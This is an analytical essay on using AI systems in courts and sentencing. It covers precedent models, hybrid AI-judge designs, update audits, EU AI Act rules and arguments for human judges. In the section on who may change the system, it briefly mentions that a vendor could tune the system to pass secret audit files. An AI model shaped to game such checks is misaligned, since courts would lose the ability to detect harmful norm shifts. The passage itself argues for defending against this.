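The rule that breaking into a garage counts as burglary of a home shows why judges' understanding of the reasons behind rules matters for legal change. Suppose courts adopted it because a burglar in an attached garage may run into the family. A judge who understands this will see that a garage three streets away is different, while one who has learned only that the system classifies garages as homes has no reason to hesitate. Both would decide ordinary cases correctly, so their records could look equally good until an unusual case arrived. If most judges became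 like the second one, there would be very little dissent even if the law freely allowed it.

Deference isn't always a mistake, though. A judge who knows he is prejudiced against a group may treat its members better if he trusts a reliable adviser instead of his own reactions. Judges also deferred to precedents and sentencing tables long before AI. An AI system that gave its reasons could improve a judge's understanding, if the judge worked through them instead of accepting the result.

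Courts could test whether an AI system makes judges worse at spotting exceptions to a rule. They could randomly assign some judges to use the system for a year, then ask all the judges to decide a set of invented cases without it. A few cases would look routine but lack the fact that justifies the usual rule. If the judges who had used the system missed more of these exceptions than their colleagues did, the system would be making the law harder to change, even if it had made their ordinary decisions more consistent.

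## How can a system follow past decisions and still allow change?

Trial courts have to follow past decisions, yet the law still changes. Higher courts and legislatures make some of the changes. Others come from judges who accept every precedent but have to decide a case with facts that no earlier court considered. The philosopher John Horty has worked out how much freedom precedents leave such judges, using a model simple enough for a computer to check.

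### A toy car in the park

H. L. A. Hart thought that all legal rules have an "open texture", a phrase that comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Hart's example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule never considered whether quiet in the park matters more than children's fun, so a judge can't settle the question with a better dictionary and has to decide which matters more. Hart thought rule-makers shouldn't try to settle every future case in advance, because they would have to settle many of them before anyone knew what was at stake.

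In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing one book. Each writer receives the chapters so far and adds another. The new chapter has to fit the earlier ones, but several continuations usually fit. The writer should choose the one that makes the whole novel best. Similarly, Dworkin argued, a judge should look for the reading of past decisions that fits them and gives them the best moral justification, and may treat a few decisions that don't fit as mistakes.

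Hart and Dworkin disagreed about what judges do in open cases. Hart thought existing law doesn't settle these cases, so the judge makes new law. Dworkin thought the law contains principles as well as rules, and the principles still guide the judge when the rules give no clear answer. An AI system that ruled on the toy car would be making law according to Hart, but according to Dworkin it would be making a moral judgment about which reading of the law is best.

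### How a precedent ranks reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains a puzzle about distinguishing. If later judges may narrow a precedent's rule whenever they see a relevant difference, it's hard to see how the rule restricts them. Part of the answer is that the narrower rule must keep all the conditions of the old one and still give the old result in the old case.

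In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) set out an alternative called the reason model, which builds on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. On this view, a precedent matters because the court ranked one side's reasons as stronger than the other's, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

Suppose a court sends a first-time offender to prison for robbery and gives his use of a weapon as its reason. The decision ranks "used a weapon" above "first offense". More exactly, a decision ranks the court's stated reason, and any larger set of reasons that includes it, above every reason or combination of reasons that the losing side had in that case. A new decision is consistent if, together with past decisions, it doesn't rank any two sets of reasons each above the other. The table applies this test to four later robberies, with the weapon case as the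 only precedent.

| Facts of the new case | Can the court impose prison? | Can the court avoid prison? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon, first offense | Yes | No |
| Weapon, injured victim, first offense | Yes | No |
| Weapon, first offense, someone coerced the robber | Yes | Yes, because of the coercion |
| Injured victim, first offense, no weapon | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, a court could avoid prison only by ranking "first offense" above "used a weapon", which contradicts the precedent. The injury in the next row only strengthens the case for prison. The first court never compared coercion with using a weapon, so a judge may rank coercion higher or lower, and either result is consistent with the precedent.

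The judge who spares the coerced robber still has to give a reason that is consistent with the precedent. The judge can cite the coercion, but citing only the first offense would contradict the precedent, because it would again rank a first offense above the weapon.

The stated reason also determines which later cases a precedent binds. Suppose the original robber had injured someone too, but the court gave only the weapon as its reason. A later first offender who used a weapon and hurt nobody must still go to prison. Horty also described a result model, which ignores the reasons courts give. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, this model requires the old outcome only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. The case for imprisoning the robber who hurt nobody is weaker than the original, so the court would be free to decide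 either way. A database that records sentences without the judges' reasons can therefore support only the result model.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that his reason model of precedent gives the same results as letting judges narrow rules under the conditions above. In the example, judges can add "unless someone coerced the robber" to "prison for using a weapon", because the original robber would still go to prison. They can't add "unless it was a first offense", because that would have spared the original robber. Horty thinks courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons from the cases that happen to reach them.

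### What the ranking can't settle

Someone has to list which facts count as reasons. Suppose a judge spares the coerced robber prison because of the coercion, and the next robber also used a weapon under coercion but has three earlier convictions. If the list includes "first offense" as a reason for leniency but omits "earlier convictions" as a reason for prison, the only listed facts in the new case are the weapon and the coercion, so the precedent requires leniency. If the list includes earlier convictions, the judge may choose either outcome. A programmer who wrote the list would therefore decide how much freedom the judge has, and nobody could tell this from the rulings.

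The first ruling on an open point also has great influence. Suppose 30 percent of judges would spare the coerced robber prison. If judges decide independently, about 30 percent of such robbers avoid prison. If the first ruling binds everyone, there is a 30 percent chance that all later robbers with the same facts avoid prison. There is a 70 percent chance that judges may imprison them all, and they must do so if the first judge's reason for prison outranked the coercion. A binding first ruling means a defendant's outcome no longer depends on which judge he draws, but the law for all of them depends on which judge happened to rule first.

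In real courts, a trial judge's sentence usually doesn't bind other judges, and appeal judges settle such points after hearing both sides. An AI system that treated its own outputs as precedents would skip that step. It could also fill the gaps in the ranking much faster than appeal courts do, before anyone had argued about most of them.

Past decisions also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic* gives an example from disputes over trade secrets. The plaintiff wins one case but loses another in which the plaintiff's claim is stronger. The precedents can then require a court to decide a third case both ways. Sentencing decisions by judges who disagreed as much as those in the Second Circuit experiment would contain many such conflicts.

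*When Precedents Clash* (2024) removes some of them by discarding any decision that ignored a binding precedent. *A Modal Logic* adds time and the hierarchy of courts, so the model can represent overruling. These extensions can help a program work out which decision stands, but not whether a court should overrule it. If people came to believe that prison does first offenders more harm than good, the original ranking would still require prison for the robber with a weapon. Courts can settle questions that past decisions left open while staying consistent with those decisions, but someone with authority has to replace a ranking that has turned out to be wrong.

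### Flagging outliers without deciding

In the least intrusive design, the judge decides first and software flags unusual decisions, as in some Chinese courts. The judge can keep a flagged decision.

How much noise this removes depends on how often the software flags a sentence. The table assumes that sentences for similar cases follow a bell curve, and that the judge moves every flagged sentence just far enough to avoid the flag.

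| Distance from the average that triggers a flag | Sentences flagged | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 5% | 8% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 13% | 22% |
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 48% |

Flagging only the most unusual sentences would help the people who received them, but it would leave most of the noise. Removing half the noise would mean questioning nearly a third of all sentences, which judges might experience as pressure to conform.

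The software's main weakness is that it treats past practice as the standard, so it would never have flagged an ordinary crack cocaine sentence. Courts could reduce the pressure on judges to conform by sending flags only to the judge who made the decision. If many judges keep flagged sentences for the same reason, courts could also pass that reason to whoever writes the guidelines.

### Deciding only settled questions

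Horty's model could be used to divide cases between an AI system and a judge. A program would check whether the precedents allow more than one outcome. If they allow only one, the AI system would apply it. Otherwise, a judge would decide the case.

The best evidence for this design is that GPT-5 gave the expected answer in every run of the damages experiment, while judges often did not, even under Wyoming's clear rule. But the facts in that experiment were neatly stated. In a real case, someone has to decide whether a threat amounted to coercion before the program can check anything, and two people may decide differently.

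The design would also leave much of the noise in place, because judges probably disagree most in open cases. Suppose 70 percent of cases are settled, and the variance of judges' sentences is four times as large in the other 30 percent. Automating all the settled cases would remove only 37 percent of the total variance (0.7 out of 0.7 + 1.2).

The norms at risk of being frozen are usually settled ones. Racial segregation on trains was settled law in 1930, and a system that handled only settled questions would have upheld it without involving a judge. Anyone who argues that a settled rule should change would therefore need a way to reach a court that can change it. The court could also send a random sample of settled cases to judges, so that judges keep seeing the rule's effects.

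### Departures that lead to revision

Another design gives judges advice, lets them depart from it if they explain why, and uses their explanations to revise it, as Breyer hoped would happen with the federal sentencing guidelines. A sentencing commission can't easily read 50,000 explanations, but an LLM could group them and identify patterns, such as 300 judges going below the recommended range for young defendants who acted under pressure from older relatives.

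*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system recording only what people prefer can register that a society stopped accepting slavery, but can't tell this progress from an arbitrary change of taste. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which also represent why people hold a value and how it connects to other values. They describe this work as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

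The federal guidelines are the best evidence that such a process can work, since the Commission revised its policies on military service and youth. But the process works only if judges give specific reasons. Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation by saying "flight risk", from which the state could learn almost nothing. Departures can also come from prejudice, as some did in Virginia, so a commission that followed the most common departures could make its advice discriminatory.

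As with the federal guidelines, nobody learns whether the judges who follow the advice agree with it. A court could find out by asking a random 2 percent of those judges to explain their decisions too, which would take little time.

### Rules that expire

A legislature can give a rule an end date, so that it lapses unless renewed. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the rule, and deadlock removes it instead of preserving it. If the 1986 cocaine minimums had come with such a date, the Senate's failure to agree in 2022 might have ended the sentencing difference between crack and powder cocaine.

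An expiry date can end a law, as when the US federal ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it after ten years. But a deadlocked legislature can let good rules expire as easily as bad ones, and renewal can become routine. Congress repeatedly extended temporary surveillance powers it had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, before some of them lapsed in 2020.

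An end date could also give a court a regular time to check how judges would decide without the AI system. As the example of the fixed sentencing rule showed, a court can't reset a rule accurately unless it knows what judges would do without the rule. Before each renewal, the court could switch the system off for a few months, or ask some judges to decide copies of real files without it. Their decisions would show whether professional opinion had changed. But a full switch-off would bring noise back into real defendants' sentences during those months, so the copied files seem better.

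### Asking several models

A court could send the same case to several models, accept their answer if they agree and call in a judge if they don't. The result wouldn't depend on which supplier's model the defendant was assigned, as it would if each case went to one model at random. Carissa Chen suggested a similar check for questions about what words mean.

The design works only if the models make different mistakes. If each of five models is wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, all five are wrong in only one case in 100,000. But if something in their shared training data makes all five err in 5 percent of cases, they are all wrong in at least one case in 20.

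Outdated norms are likely to cause this kind of shared mistake, because all the models were trained on the same old decisions. Their agreement would be least reliable just after opinion changes. A court could include a model trained mainly on recent rulings and treat its disagreement with the others as a warning.

### Trying two answers on purpose

Judges A and B disagree about whether a robber's youth should reduce the sentence, so a young robber's sentence depends on which judge hears the case. A sentencing commission could replace this accidental variation with a planned trial. For 18 months, randomly chosen courthouses would give young robbers a two-year reduction, while the others would give none. Each courthouse would treat its defendants equally. The commission could then compare how many young robbers reoffended under each policy and choose one policy for everyone.

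Dane County shows that a court will accept a randomized trial of advice. A trial of sentencing policies would require a court to accept more, because the commission would knowingly treat similar people differently. The commission could limit the unfairness by testing only reductions from the current sentence. Nobody would then fare worse than under existing law, a protection the present lottery lacks.

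The trial could show whether shorter sentences lead to more crime, but not how much a 19-year-old is to blame. Even if the two groups reoffended equally often, Judge B could still say that shorter sentences were unfair to the victims.

### An appeal to a person

The AI system could also make the first decision and let anyone who dislikes it ask for a human judge. EU data protection law already gives people a similar right, with exceptions, when a purely automated decision has legal effects on them. Abramowicz argues in *Law's Cost Disease* that AI could make legal services much cheaper and allow more cases to go to trial. Courts could spend some of the savings on hearings for people who object.

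Appeals correct individual cases, though, and most people don't appeal. Suppose a system gives 1,000 defendants sentences that are a year too long. If 50 appeal and half win, 25 serve the right sentence and 975 still serve the extra year. The successful appeals help other defendants only if the court must change the system's answer for later cases and reopen the earlier ones.

A person who reviews the system's work may also defer to it. Judges could avoid this by reaching their own decision before seeing the system's. They would need the power to reject the norm as well as its application, because a reviewer who may check only whether the system added up the points correctly can't change the norm.

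### Who may change the system?

All of these designs need updates, and whoever controls the updates can change norms. The change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 corrected the answer to the Wyoming damages question, but another update could unintentionally make prison sentences slightly longer. No single defendant would notice an extra month, but across 10,000 sentences it would add up to about 833 years in prison.

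A court can detect such a shift by running the same case files through the old and new versions before installing the update. Suppose the update lengthens sentences by one month on average, and the changes in individual sentences have a standard deviation of six months. The court would need about 280 files to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. It should also run the old version twice, to see how much its answers vary without any update. The files have to stay secret, or the vendor could tune the system to pass.

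It is harder to decide which changes the vendor may make alone. Correctly applying an amended statute is a repair. Giving more weight to youth changes a norm, so a public body should approve it after hearing objections, as the Sentencing Commission does with its amendments. The boundary won't always be clear. A vendor that makes its model "less harsh" after complaints may consider this a repair, even though it has taken a side in the disagreement between Judges A and B.

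Public approval takes time. Edelman and colleagues list slow renegotiation among the main reasons institutions drift away from what people value, because democratic feedback can take years or decades while technology changes quickly. A court that refuses every update until a commission has met avoids unnoticed changes, but it keeps known errors until then. It could correct these errors immediately and hold back only the updates that change answers on contested points.

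A court can get more control by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, since the vendor then can't alter or withdraw it. But the court needs staff who can maintain the system, and a model that nobody maintains will keep giving old answers.

### What the rules require now

The most detailed law on this is the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it classifies a system as high-risk if courts use it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to the facts. Purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from judgments, is outside this category. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but humans must make the final decisions.

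Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. If a system keeps learning after release, its designers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later training. A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

The Act treats outlier audits more lightly. A system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only detects departures from earlier decision patterns and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human decision without proper human review. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. EU law counts an assessment of someone's performance at work as profiling, so an audit of named judges might not qualify.

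The Act gives suppliers considerable freedom to update their systems. A substantial change requires a new compliance assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial. Suppliers of systems for courts generally carry out these assessments themselves.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the systems listed in Annex III, including those for courts, will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act takes full effect in 2028.

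The guidance from UNESCO and the Council of Europe isn't binding. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, people may hand over control to AI in limited settings, but they remain responsible, and AI generally should not make life-and-death decisions. UNESCO's later guidelines for courts treat AI as an aid to judges and call for human oversight.

The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems says judges should be able to examine the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and to reject the result because of the features of the case. It also says people in court should learn whether an AI system's proposed solution is binding, and should be able to have a court hear their case directly.

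These texts protect a judge's power to decide an individual case differently. That power does little to correct a norm that has become wrong for ordinary cases, as Crootof argued about overrides. None of the texts requires a court to count how often its judges depart from the software's advice, or to set a date for reconsidering the norms built into the software.

### Must judges be human?

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts that AI can help judges work through huge amounts of material, for example in fraud cases, but thinks it should never replace them (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). He argued in June 2026 that judges need empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that their impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as their logic. He also expects people to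 accept a defeat less readily if it seems to come from a machine.

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira. He argues that a court has authority over the parties only if a human judge has written reasons for the particular case and can defend them. He thinks a statistical system can't supply such reasons, however accurate it is overall, because its outputs rest on correlations. He would allow AI to support decisions as long as the human's reasons remain their legal basis.

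The best reply is to compare AI with real judges. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's irrelevant character swayed the judges, but their written reasons didn't mention it. A judge's reasons can therefore be sincere and specific to the case and still not explain the result. LLMs can also write reasons for a particular case, and those reasons may explain their answers just as poorly.

Legal scholars have made different versions of this reply. Abramowicz notes that Eugene Volokh would accept AI judges if their opinions were persuasive enough, and that Aziz Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" over a right to a human one. Sumption's prediction about public acceptance can also be tested. In experiments published in 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave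 the parties a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret.

Huq's standard works best for predictions, which a court can check against what happens. A court can't use outcomes to check whether a machine's recommended sentence for a burglary is deserved. Persuasiveness is a doubtful substitute for that check, because an opinion can be persuasive even when the rule it supports is bad.

The argument for human judges is therefore strongest where precedents leave a choice between values, and where someone claims that a settled ranking of values is wrong. Judges can answer for such choices in public, and other judges can openly disagree with them. The argument is weaker in routine cases, where the only effect of empathy may be that likable defendants do better.
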